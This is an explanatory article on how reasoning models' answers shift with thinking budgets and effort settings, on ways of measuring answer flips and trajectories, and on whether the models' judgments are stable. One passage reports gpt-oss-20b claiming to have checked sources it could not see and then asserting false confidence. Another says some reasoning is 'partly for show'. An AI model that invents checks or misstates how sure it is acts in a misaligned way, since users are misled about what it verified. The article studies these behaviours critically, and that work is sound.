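# How reasoning models change their answers with thinking time, and whether their judgments are stable attitudes

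## Reasoning models and how the length of their thinking is set

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its final answer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba all offer such models, and most of them let the customer ask for more or less thinking. The same model can answer the same question differently depending on how long it thought. This complicates testing, since a score or verdict then applies to a model at a certain setting rather than to the model in general. It also complicates talk of what a model believes or values. If a model calls an act permissible after a hundred words of reasoning and wrong after a thousand, it isn't obvious that it holds either view. That depends on why the answer changed, and to find out, researchers have to vary the amount of thinking and nothing else, which is harder than the controls make it look.

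### Tokens, traces and chance

A language model writes in tokens, units of text about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back in. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while random sampling draws a token in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the more probable tokens, and at temperature zero sampling becomes greedy decoding. Under random sampling, the same model can give different answers to the same question at the same setting. These differences are called sampling noise, and a claim about the effect of longer thinking is weak until someone has measured them.

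In practice, some noise remains even with greedy decoding. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the texts diverge from that token on. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book of measurements on open models, Verma (2026) changed only the routine that computes one part of the network, and 39 to 55 percent of prompts produced different text. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) asked five models for yes-or-no verdicts on 100 moral scenarios, three times at each setting. The verdicts differed between repeats on up to seven of the scenarios, with some variation even in models running at temperature zero.

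A reasoning model first writes a reasoning trace, which works through the problem in ordinary language, then a special end-of-thinking marker, and then the final answer. Thinking can change the answer because the model computes each token from all the tokens before it, including those in the trace. Customers may see little of the trace. OpenAI bills for reasoning tokens without showing them, and Google returns summaries.

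Suppose a model is asked whether a traveller will be on time for a 1:30 meeting. The train leaves at 11:40 and takes 95 minutes, and the meeting is twenty minutes' walk from the station. After a short trace, the model might round 95 minutes to an hour and a half, conclude that the train arrives at 1:10 and the walk ends at 1:30, and answer yes. With a longer trace, the same model might redo the sum, find that the train arrives at 1:15 and the walk ends at 1:35, and answer no. With an even longer trace, it might consider whether a brisk walker could save five minutes, and return to yes. Each change of answer is a flip. Only the first flip corrects a mistake, and no one could work that out from the number of tokens alone.

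### Caps, budgets and effort levels

The crudest way to limit thinking is a hard cap. The software stops the model after a fixed number of tokens, in mid-sentence if need be, and the model gets no warning. Verma shows how badly this can distort a measurement. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, solved 93.18 percent of 1,319 grade-school maths problems under a cap of 1,024 tokens and 0.08 percent under a cap of eight, because at eight tokens every output broke off before it got anywhere. At 256 tokens the score was about 52 percent, and 59 percent of outputs broke off. All that was with the thinking mode off. With thinking on, a cap of 256 left room for a trace of 256 tokens and no answer, and accuracy came to 8.4 percent. (Presumably the scoring program sometimes found the right number inside the unfinished trace.)

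Commercial models have the same problem at higher token counts. OpenAI's output limit covers both the reasoning and the visible answer, so a run can use the whole allowance on reasoning and return nothing, yet still be charged in full. The company advises new users to leave at least 25,000 tokens free, but even that can be too little. In the guessing game of *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at its high setting used between 30,000 and 61,000 tokens for thinking on a single call, and reached its 64,000-token output limit before completing the answer. Raising the limit did not help because the thinking grew to fill it, so the experiment used the model's medium setting instead.

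A softer control is the token budget, a number of thinking tokens that the customer sets and the model works towards. Anthropic introduced one for its Claude models, with a minimum of 1,024 tokens. Its documentation page, *Extended thinking*, calls the budget "a target rather than a strict cap". Claude may stop well short of it, and only the separate limit on total output is strict. Google's version, for the Gemini 2.5 series, accepts up to 32,768 tokens on the largest model, and Google warns that the model may go over or under the budget.

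Anthropic and Google are phasing out numeric token budgets. Claude models from 4.7 onwards reject them, and Google recommends named levels for Gemini 3 and later. The usual control at the end of 2026 is therefore a named effort level. OpenAI lists seven, from none through low, medium and high to max, though not every model supports all of them. Anthropic has five, from low to max, and Google has four, from minimal to high.

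According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the software writes the chosen effort level into the prompt, and the model responds as it was trained to. On each request the model can then think a lot, a little or, at the lower levels, not at all. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) describes the three effort levels of gpt-oss, a pair of open models from OpenAI, as adjusting a length budget for the trace, but nothing enforces that budget token by token. Anthropic's *Effort* notes that the setting also changes how long the visible answer is and how often the model uses tools. An experimenter who attributes the difference between low and high effort to reasoning alone is therefore assuming that these other changes don't matter.

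Many studies need a baseline with no thinking, but several of the newest models no longer allow one. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects the level "none". Google does not let customers turn thinking off in Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the "minimal" level elsewhere in the Gemini 3 series does not guarantee that thinking is off. AWS's documentation page *Adaptive thinking* lists Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 among the models that return an error when a request tries to disable thinking. Older models still allow the comparison, but researchers can't simply repeat it on their successors.

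Sometimes a third party stands between the request and the model. OpenRouter is a gateway, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models through one interface, and researchers like it because a single parameter then covers the whole panel. The parameter does not mean the same thing everywhere. As OpenRouter's *Reasoning Tokens* explains, the gateway passes a token limit straight to Claude models that take one, but for models that know only effort levels it converts the limit into a level. It also converts the other way. For a Claude model with a token budget, the rule is

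budget = max(min(output limit × ratio, 128,000), 1,024),

with a ratio of 0.95 for the highest level the gateway offers, then 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and finally 0.1 for minimal. A customer who asks for medium effort with an output limit of 10,000 tokens gets a budget of 5,000, and one who asks for minimal effort gets 1,024, since a tenth of the limit would fall below the floor. For Gemini 3 models the gateway forwards the number, and Google then turns it into one of its own levels. Google publishes no token counts for those levels, so the researcher who typed "4,096" has no way of knowing in advance what the number became.

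Another way to limit a model's thinking is to write the limit into the question. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, told Qwen3-14B to be concise and gave it a token limit, which they varied from 512 to 16,384. The instruction shortened the typical trace by 12 to 17 percent, but the size of the limit made almost no difference. On 198 graduate-level science questions, the median trace was about 3,740 tokens at the tightest limit and 3,925 at the loosest. The model stayed within the limit 1.9 percent of the time at 512 tokens and 99.2 percent of the time at 16,384, mostly because the higher limit exceeded what it would have written anyway.

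Finally, budget forcing edits the trace directly instead of asking the model to think for longer or shorter. To shorten thinking, the researcher inserts the end-of-thinking marker at a chosen point, and the model goes on to its final answer. To lengthen it, the researcher replaces the marker with the word "Wait" when the model is about to stop thinking, and the model continues. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) used two versions. One repeats the "Wait" replacement a chosen number of times without fixing the total length, up to the model's maximum of about 32,000 tokens. The other keeps adding "Wait" until the trace reaches an exact token count, then lets the marker through. The exact version is the only control described here that both lengthens a trace and fixes its final size. Budget forcing requires write access to the trace, which companies that hide the trace do not give their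 customers. Evidence from cut or prolonged traces therefore comes mainly from models with downloadable weights, such as Qwen3 and gpt-oss.

### What models do with the budget

The amount of thinking a user requests is the thinking budget. The number of reasoning tokens the model then uses is the realized length. Plenty of published work reports only the budget, and the best illustration of why that is a mistake comes from Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, a study of whether familiar decision biases shrink when models think longer (they did not reliably do so). Kraishan sent 30 short management scenarios with numbered options through OpenRouter, sampled each version ten times, and requested ceilings of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens. For every call, the study also logged how many reasoning tokens the provider reported. The average counts were these:

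| Requested ceiling | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Claude stayed within the ceiling on every call and used far fewer tokens than the higher ceilings allowed. Doubling the ceiling from 4,096 to 8,192 added only 45 tokens. GPT-5.1 used the same small number of tokens at every ceiling above zero. Kraishan attributes this to the gateway, which converted the three ceilings into an effort setting. That is probably right, though short multiple-choice cases may also have needed little thinking at any level. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 still produced thinking when the request was for none, and at the 1,024 setting 79 percent of DeepSeek's calls and 52 percent of Qwen's exceeded the limit. This is less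 surprising given the gateway's documentation, which lists Gemini, Claude and some Qwen models as accepting a token limit, and OpenAI and Grok models as accepting an effort level, but doesn't list DeepSeek under either.

GPT-5.1 did no extra thinking when the requested ceiling was raised across an eightfold range. A plot of its answers against that ceiling would be nearly flat, but this wouldn't show that its judgments are robust to extra thinking. Kraishan instead uses the realized count as the dose, on a logarithmic scale where one step is roughly a doubling. This is a clear improvement, though it has a drawback, discussed below.

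Madur had the same problem when comparing moral verdicts with thinking off and with light thinking on, using whatever each provider offers as its light setting. In the thinking condition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 33 reasoning tokens a call, GPT-5.5 84, Gemini 3 Flash 532, DeepSeek-V3.1 912 and Qwen3.5 2,639, so the highest average was about 80 times the lowest. Claude was given a budget of 1,024 tokens and used about 3% of it. The standard deviation of its count was 45, larger than the mean, which suggests that many calls contained almost no thinking. The settings themselves also weren't quite equivalent. GPT-5.5 ran at medium effort even though OpenAI offers low, and Gemini's "off" condition was really its minimal level. Madur discloses all this and warns against ranking the five models by how much thinking changed their verdicts. Comparing thinking on and off within one model is still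 valid, but for Claude the difference is only a sentence or two of thinking.

The actual length of a model's thinking also depends heavily on the task. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports average lengths for six models reasoning with no tight limit, ranging from 4,844 tokens for Gemini 3 Flash to 18,099 for Qwen 3.6 Plus. Gemini 3 Flash used only 532 on Madur's moral scenarios at the low thinking level. Token counts aren't strictly comparable between companies because each family of models divides text into tokens differently.

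### Four ways to compare short thinking with long

A study's finding that a model's answer changed "with more thinking" could come from any of four quite different experiments, and they support different conclusions.

A researcher can get a forced early answer by cutting a finished trace at some point, adding the end-of-thinking marker and making the model answer at once. Everything before the cut is identical to the original run, so the wording of the trace cannot have changed by chance. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* applied its limits to stored outputs for this reason. Chance can still affect the answer the model writes after the cut, so Carlon and colleagues instead took the answer letter to which the model gave the highest probability. To check that the content of the cut trace matters and not just its presence, they replaced it with reasoning of the same length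 from another question, and accuracy fell by about 18 percentage points in both models they tried.

Cutting a trace short shows which answer the text so far would yield, but not whether the model had settled on it. If the train example stops after the first rough sum, the forced answer is yes, but the next line of the original trace may have corrected that sum. A model given a limit beforehand might also organize its work differently, which an unexpected stop can't show.

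The reverse operation is to extend a trace by adding "Wait" where the model would have stopped. The earlier text again stays fixed, so this is a fair test of what happens when that particular run continues. But "Wait" may also prompt the model to look for a mistake, because the word tends to precede an objection in the ordinary writing the model learned from. If the answer then changes, either the extra thinking or the hint of doubt could be the cause. Trying other words in the same place would help separate the two. Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul ask whether other keywords can work in *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, and they also report that extending the trace helps in some cases and not in others. Another difficulty is that what a model writes when it is kept from stopping may not resemble the thinking it would do on a harder question that needed a longer trace. And unless decoding is greedy,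 the continuation is one random draw among many, so a single extension is weak evidence.

A fresh run at another budget is closest to what users do when they move a setting from low to high, and it directly tests whether the model tends to answer differently at the two settings. It is harder to tell whether the amount of thinking caused the difference. The second run has a new trace from the first token on, so sampling noise alone can flip the answer, and the experimenter needs repeated runs at each budget to know how many flips to expect from noise. Changing an effort level also changes the prompt, and a hard cap can cut the thinking off before it finishes.

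*Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) shows how far truncation can mislead. The study ran four open models with greedy decoding on 2,017 questions at seven hard caps, from 64 to 4,096 tokens. On grade-school maths, Qwen3 32B got 11.7 percent of questions right at one cap and wrong at a larger one. Setting aside runs that hit the cap, which count as wrong whatever the trace contained, left 3.3 percent. The paper attributes these remaining cases to harm from extra thinking, which is hard to accept because a hard cap is not part of the text the model works from. A greedy run that finished by itself under a cap of 1,024 should come out word for word the same under 4,096, with no extra thinking. Small numerical differences between runs look like the better explanation, unless the hosting service somehow passes the cap on to the model.

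Even with sound data, a comparison of fresh runs can confuse better reasoning with finishing sooner. Carlon and colleagues let gpt-oss finish reasoning at low or medium effort, then cut off a high-effort run on the same question at the same length. Answers from the completed low- and medium-effort runs were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than those from the cut-off high-effort runs. When runs were compared at a common limit of 512 tokens, most of the advantage came from the lower-effort runs having already finished. Where both runs were still going, the differences were smaller and went in both directions, so the accuracy gap does not prove that low effort reasons more efficiently. High effort could reach higher final accuracy when allowed to finish.

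The weakest evidence comes from studies that sort runs by the length they happened to have, rather than assigning lengths. Long traces usually end differently from short ones, but the difference usually reflects the questions more than the thinking, since hard questions produce both long traces and wrong answers. In the data of Carlon and colleagues, only 18.7 percent of Qwen3-14B's traces on the graduate science questions were still running at 8,192 tokens, and only 9.1 percent of the smaller gpt-oss model's were. The questions that produced these long traces are not a fair sample of the full set. Studies that keep only the runs that finished within a cap have the opposite bias, because those runs lean towards easy questions.

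Comparing long and short runs of the same question controls for difficulty, but not for other causes of length. A run may be long because the model made an early mistake and spent two thousand tokens recovering, or because it kept switching approaches, which counts as underthinking when an abandoned approach could still have worked. In such cases the problem caused the length, and cutting the run shorter would not have prevented it. Kraishan's remedy also has this limitation. For Claude, most of the variation in realized length comes from the ceilings set by the experiment, so a trend across those lengths is some evidence about the effect of thinking. The ceilings had little effect on DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, whose realized lengths varied mostly for other reasons. A slope fitted to their lengths, even question by question, is closer to a comparison of runs that happened to differ in length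 than to an experiment.

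## How the favored answer moves during a single run

Researchers force an early answer after every sentence of a single trace to get an answer trajectory, which shows whether and when the answer changed during the run. It is less clear whether the trajectory shows what the model favored at each point, because the model gave these answers only when interrupted.

### From a trace to a trajectory

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, first let the model write a complete trace and split it into n sentences. They then gave the model the question with no trace, inserted the end-of-thinking marker and the opening characters of an answer, and recorded what came next as A_0. They repeated this with the first sentence of the trace in place to get A_1, with the first two sentences to get A_2, and so on up to A_n, which follows the whole trace.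 The count of changes is

switches = number of steps t from 0 to n − 1 where A_t ≠ A_(t+1).

Take the train question again, now in multiple-choice form. When does the traveller reach the meeting: A (1:10), B (1:30), C (1:35) or D (1:55)? An invented trace of eight sentences might go like this:

| t | Sentence added to the trace | Forced answer A_t |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no trace) | B |
| 1 | The train leaves at 11:40 and takes 95 minutes. | B |
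| 2 | That is about an hour and a half, so it gets in at 1:10. | A |
| 3 | The walk takes twenty minutes, which makes 1:30. | B |
| 4 | So the traveller is just on time. | B |
| 5 | But 95 minutes is five minutes more than an hour and a half. | C |
| 6 | The train really gets in at 1:15. | C |
| 7 | Adding the walk gives 1:35. | C |
| 8 | The answer is 1:35. | C |

The answer switches three times, the last time between A_4 and A_5, so three of the eight sentences come after it has stopped changing. The A at step 2 lasts only one step. Datta and colleagues call this a transient flip, meaning that the model leaves an answer and returns to it within a few steps. They also compute a smoothed trajectory, in which a new answer counts only once it has held for a set number of steps in a row. If that number is three, the smoothed trajectory switches only once, from B to C at sentence 7.

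### How often the answer changes

Datta and colleagues ran this procedure on four Qwen3 models and on gpt-oss-20b at medium and high effort, using 1,000 traces for most tasks and 500 for maths. The ranges below cover all six model settings.

| Task | Items with no switch | Average switches | Average after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 50–68% | 2.2–4.3 | 0.4–0.8 |
| Maths with a numeric answer | 8–31% | 6.8–13.8 | 1.1–2.7 |
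| Writing a search query | 54–88% | 0.2–0.9 | 0.0–0.4 |
| Choosing a tool | 87–99% | 0.0–0.8 | 0.0–0.1 |

So on half or more of the multiple-choice items, the model gave the same answer with no trace as after the full trace, and no other answer in between. The paper's headline figure, that Qwen3-4B changes its answer on only 32 percent of queries, is an average that includes tool choice, where almost no answers change, and maths, where about 80 percent do. Making Qwen3-4B answer without thinking lowered its accuracy by about 15 points on the multiple-choice questions and 60 on maths.

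Keeping the same answer throughout a run also doesn't show that the model knows it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, the answer never changed in 39 percent of runs, but accuracy was 5.2 percent, so most of those unchanged answers must have been wrong.

In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut each trace into tenths by token count. At each cut they recorded the probability of every answer letter, for three Qwen3 models and both gpt-oss models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 31–42 percent with no trace to 49–73 percent with the full trace. On MMLU-Pro, about 12,000 exam questions with ten options each, it rose from 40–50 percent to 61–79 percent. The steepest gains came in the last 40 percent of the trace. When only the start and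 end are compared, the models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one on 7–11 percent of the GPQA questions and 4–5 percent of the MMLU-Pro questions, and they switched from wrong to correct on more.

This fits Datta and colleagues' results better than their title suggests. If the model's answer never changes on half the items and changes from wrong to right on most of the rest, accuracy rises steadily even though the answer to a typical item stays the same. The order of the tokens in the trace matters as well as their content, since most of the gain disappeared when Ballon and colleagues shuffled them.

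Datta and colleagues interpret the text after the last switch as explanation of a decision the model has already made. On multiple-choice questions, that text was 35 to 47 percent of the trace. Some of it is surely padding, but the last switch can be identified only once the trace is complete. In the train example, sentences 6 and 7 come after the last switch and contain the arithmetic that confirms the answer. If that arithmetic had come out differently, the answer could have changed again, which would have put the "decision" at a later step.

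*VERS* (2026), a paper on steering reasoning models, tested whether more thinking helps after a model's answer has settled. On 387 questions, a model thought until four forced answers in a row agreed, which typically took about 540 tokens. From that same text, it either stopped thinking and wrote an answer or continued as normal. Continuing was 3.9 points more accurate overall, and 7.1 points more accurate on questions where the settled answer was wrong. So the extra thinking corrects some mistakes, though it changes nothing for most questions.

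### Why an interrupted high-effort run can do worse

Researchers can plot an answer trajectory against the fraction of the trace completed or the number of tokens generated, and the choice matters when traces differ in length. At 512 tokens, a low-effort run may have finished while a high-effort run on the same question is still listing possible approaches. Forcing an answer from both runs at that point means comparing a final answer with one given partway through the reasoning.

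Carlon and colleagues found that completed low- and medium-effort runs of gpt-oss were more accurate than high-effort runs cut off at the same length. At 512 tokens, pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished contributed between 3.4 and 15.8 points of the gap, while pairs in which neither run had finished contributed between −1.0 and 3.2. The traces differ from early on (a classifier could identify the effort level with 70 percent accuracy from the first 64 tokens), but this difference had little effect on the accuracy of unfinished runs.

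The completed runs were also much more confident when they were wrong. In 21 to 36 percent of cases, the completed lower-effort runs gave the correct option a probability below one in ten thousand, compared with 0.2 to 12 percent for the interrupted high-effort runs. The interrupted runs still spread their probability over several options, so their most probable option was wrong more often. The finished run is therefore the better choice for a user who needs a single answer at 512 tokens, but the unfinished one may be a better guide to how doubtful the question is.

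### Reversals that help and confidence that misleads

The same kind of movement appears in latent reasoning models, which do not think in text but repeat a computation on their internal state before producing any words. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied one with 3.5 billion parameters that, in this study, passes its state through the same four layers 30 times. Its training varied the number of passes, so without any interruption prompt, the output layers can convert the state after any pass into the answer probabilities the model would give if it stopped there.

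On 260 four-choice questions, the model typically first spread its probability over the options, then settled on one, and then either strengthened that choice or dropped it. When asked what starfish are if they are not fish, it first settled on "fish" and then moved to "echinoderm". Cui and Ye counted a reversal when one answer led for at least three passes and a different answer later led for at least three and became the final answer. Reversals occurred in 32 percent of cases, and accuracy in those cases was 34 percent higher than in the others. The 34 percent is presumably a relative increase, because about 52 percent of reversals ended on the correct answer, and a gap of 34 percentage points would put accuracy in the other cases at 18 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

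In 72 percent of reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. This suggests that the model first answered by quick association and then checked more carefully. But the breakdown of abandoned answers adds up to 100 percent without including any correct ones. Either the model never abandoned a correct answer or, more likely, the breakdown leaves those cases out. If it does, it does not show how often the model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

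On factual recall, longer thinking can have the opposite effect. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave 14 reasoning models factual questions without a search tool and told most of them to answer only when sure. On SimpleQA, a set of short questions with one right answer, the share of questions that gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly rose by 25 percentage points from low to high effort. For 95 percent of the new errors, the model had declined to answer at low effort.

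In one trace, gpt-oss-20b tried to recall when a researcher received an honor and first wrote "maybe in 2005". It then wrote about checking the man's CV and a list on the organization's website, neither of which it could see. After that it wrote that it was "fairly sure" of 2005, which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias because the model invented support for a guess it had already made.

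They also report that the wrong final answer first appeared 46 percent of the way through the trace at low effort and 17 percent of the way through at high effort. At high effort, then, the model spent a larger share of its thinking on an answer it had already written down. This is weaker evidence of earlier commitment than the percentages suggest, because high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so 17 percent of one is probably more tokens than 46 percent of a low-effort trace.

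Why would thinking correct the starfish answer and entrench the date? The likeliest reason is that the model had learned what starfish are and needed more computation to override an association, whereas the date was not there to recover. Zhao and colleagues put this as an inequality. If A is the true answer, M the trained model and R its response to a given question, then

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A model thinking on its own cannot produce more information about a fact than it got from training. When they gave GPT-5 mini a search tool on a set of hard retrieval questions, more thinking raised accuracy from 41 to 53 percent and halved the share of wrong answers. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy where it was and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 points.

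*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar pattern on forecasting questions. On 67 percent of them, the answer a model gave without thinking matched its usual answer after thinking. Thinking mostly raised the probability of the answer that already led, and when the immediate answer was wrong, the right one was usually not among the candidate answers.

### The martingale test

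A good reasoner reverses its answer or grows more confident when it finds a reason to, so neither change is a fault in itself. Probability theory offers a way to tell when such a change is a fault, even for questions with no known answer. It uses credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1.

Suppose a reasoner has a credence of 0.60 in some claim and is about to check one more consideration. If the check supports the claim, credence will rise to 0.80, and if not, it will fall to 0.30. For 0.60 to be the right credence now, the check must have a 60 percent chance of supporting the claim, because

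0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.60.

Now suppose that across many questions of this kind, the check supports the claim 80 percent of the time. The average later credence is then 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.70. Anyone who had noticed the pattern could predict a rise of 0.10 before the check took place, and the reasoner should have started at 0.70. The general rule is that the expected later credence, given the present one, equals the present one:

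E[later credence | present credence] = present credence.

A rational reasoner's present credence is the average of its possible later credences, weighted by how likely each is. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale.

A single trajectory can't fail this test, because a rise from 0.60 to 0.95 is fine if falls on other questions balance it. Confidence in whichever answer is ahead can also rise without failing the test. In the example with the 60 percent chance, the reasoner ends up either 0.80 confident in the claim or 0.70 confident in its denial, so its confidence in the leading answer rises from 0.60 to an average of 0.76 although it does nothing wrong. Ballon and colleagues found that confidence rose along the trace, as it would for a perfect reasoner. The problem in their data is that by the end the models were nearly as confident in wrong answers as in right ones,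 and more than a quarter of the final answers on GPQA Diamond were wrong.

Helpful reversals, however, can fail the test. If a model regularly gives a credence of 0.8 to the answer that sounds closest to the question and then drops it, its credence in such answers falls predictably. Its early confidence was too high, even if its final answers are good.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the rule into a measurement for language models. They take the credence at an early point in the reasoning, b, and the change by a later point, Δb, for many questions, and fit the line

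Δb = M × b + constant.

The slope M is the Martingale Score, and it should be near zero for a rational reasoner. Suppose a model's credences on four questions start at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and end at 0.14, 0.38, 0.62 and 0.86. The changes are −0.06, −0.02, +0.02 and +0.06, so their slope against the starting credences is 0.2. High credences went up and low ones went down, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

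They tested six models on forecasting questions, contested opinions from the forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a paper. With step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and topic. It averaged 0.037 per reasoning step for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. Instructing models to think critically helped on forecasts but not reliably elsewhere. On forecasting questions, setups with scores further from zero predicted less accurately.

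One weakness of the method is that the credences come from a second model, usually GPT-4o, which read the reasoning and estimated how strongly it supported the claim. A systematic error in those estimates could explain the positive scores, for example if the second model treated a longer list of arguments as a sign of greater conviction. Random errors can't explain them, because an early credence that is too high by chance makes the later change look too low, which pushes the slope down.

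A positive slope can also come from excessive caution at the start. A model that first says 0.6 when what it knows supports 0.7 will move predictably towards 0.7 as it thinks, and so fail the test without protecting a prior view. The slope's link with worse forecasts counts against this explanation, at least for forecasts. No such check exists for contested opinions, where the scores were highest. Of the six models, only DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model in the sense used here. Without special prompting, its scores were positive on all three topics (0.021, 0.050 and 0.068), but He and colleagues note that they did not study reasoning models systematically.

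### Does the interruption produce the answer?

All the trajectories from text-based traces depend on stopping a model partway through its work. Someone interrupted while adding up a bill may give the subtotal without believing it is the total. The forced answer of 1:10 in the train example is the same kind of error.

A model forced to answer early can get a problem wrong even when it would solve it by continuing to reason. In *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning traces after 10 percent of their length and made the model answer immediately. Asked for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 and so on up to − 100, it answered 50 instead of −50. Asked for the square root of the result of applying f(x) = 2^x four times, starting from 1, it gave 4, an intermediate result, instead of 256. When allowed to continue freely from the same point, it solved both problems in all eight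 tries. Across 500 maths problems, the forced answer at 10 percent was right 34 percent of the time, while on about 70 percent of problems at least three quarters of the free continuations were right.

Free continuations don't establish Wang and Zhu's conclusion that the model knows the answer before it can say it, because a continuation gives the model the rest of its thinking time. Qwen3-32B was right 82 percent of the time on these problems in ordinary runs, so most continuations would also succeed from an empty trace, when nobody would claim that the model already knew the answer. Wang and Zhu also found that accuracy fell by less than three points when they replaced 30 percent of the early tokens with random ones. They take this as a sign that the answer is deeply embedded in the model's state, but it is at least as likely that the model solved the problem afresh.

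Their evidence does show that when a model is forced to answer a maths question early, its answer is often a fragment of a calculation. The gap between forced and free answers shrank from 54 points at 10 percent of the trace to under 5 points at 70 percent, so this happens mainly early in the trace.

The form of the interruption can also matter. In the *VERS* experiment, returning the settled forced answer gave 39.5 percent accuracy, while letting the model close its thinking and write an answer freely gave 49.4 percent. But a model that writes freely may keep reasoning in its answer. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that after researchers inserted the end-of-thinking marker, models sometimes continued reasoning and later produced a second marker. *OS-Pruner* (2026) reports the same behavior in several models cut off very early, though not in gpt-oss-20b.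 Datta and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by fixing the answer format, and Ballon and colleagues by reading a single letter.

Reading the model's answer from a single letter can also mislead. Qwen3-8B often ended its trace with a formatting command that draws a box around the answer. For some reason, this command pushed the next letter towards A, so measured accuracy dropped over the last tenth of the trace. Ballon and colleagues caught this only because they had looked at every tenth of the trace. Rewording the text that forces the answer made little difference to their results.

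One way to test the objection is to let the model continue after a forced answer and see whether it ends on the same answer. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) did this with a small model, at 379 points where the forced answer was correct. At 348 of them, all four fresh continuations kept that answer. But a model that can solve a problem will tend to reach the right answer wherever it starts, so wrong forced answers make a better test. Carlon and colleagues continued Qwen traces whose early answer was wrong, and 36 to 56 percent of the long continuations ended on that same wrong answer. That is more than guessing would produce, although some questions probably lead a model to the same mistake on every run.

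The strongest evidence against the objection comes from reading the model's activations without interrupting it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that predict a model's final answer from its internal activations. They compared the probes with forced answers along the same traces of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. On MMLU-Redux, which consists mostly of recall questions, both methods predicted the final answer well from the start, while another model that read only the text of the trace could not predict it until much later. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually together. If the interruption created the forced answers, it is hard to see why the activations in an uninterrupted run would follow the same pattern.

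A probe that predicts the final answer may be detecting where the model is likely to end up rather than a view it already holds. If a question is easy, its answer can be predictable before the model has worked on it. But the agreement makes it likely that the model does commit early on recall questions, and that its later reasoning on them is partly for show. Boppana and colleagues stopped the model once the probe was confident, which cut token use by up to 80 percent on MMLU-Redux and 30 percent on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy.

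The objection therefore affects some of the numbers more than others. Interrupting a model in the middle of a calculation adds switches, so the 7 to 14 switches per trace in maths are probably too many, and the smoothed counts of 1 to 3 are closer to the number of real changes of answer. The same errors can't easily explain why half the multiple-choice trajectories had no switches. To produce that result, the interruption would have to push the model towards the same letter at every step, including the last, where Carlon and colleagues found that forced answers matched the model's own completed answers at least 98 percent of the time.

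## How often the answer changes between budgets

Raising a model's effort setting starts a new run rather than continuing the old one, so sampling noise alone can change the answer. Many reports of models "overthinking" count changed answers without checking how many would have changed in a rerun at the same setting.

### Positive and negative flips

*When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) calls a change from a wrong answer to a right one a positive flip, and a change from right to wrong a negative flip. Its flip ratio is the number of negative flips divided by the number of positive ones, so a ratio above 1 means the model loses more correct answers than it gains at the larger budget. A change from one wrong answer to another is also a flip, but it doesn't affect the score. For tests with several budgets, Guedes de Souza and Panisson call a question non-monotone if the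 model gets it right at one budget and wrong at a larger one.

A benchmark score reveals only the balance between gains and losses:

change in number of correct answers = positive flips − negative flips.

If a model scores 60 out of 100 at both budgets, it may have changed none of its answers, or it may have changed as many as 40 from right to wrong and another 40 from wrong to right.

Flips also partly cancel out in real scores. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models from mid-2026 at several effort levels. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra high. At extra high, it failed eight tasks it had solved at high and solved five it had failed. Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab, solved 16 more of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond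 at medium effort than at low, gaining 21 and losing five. Each of the eight models failed at least one Terminal-Bench task at its highest effort that it had solved at its lowest.

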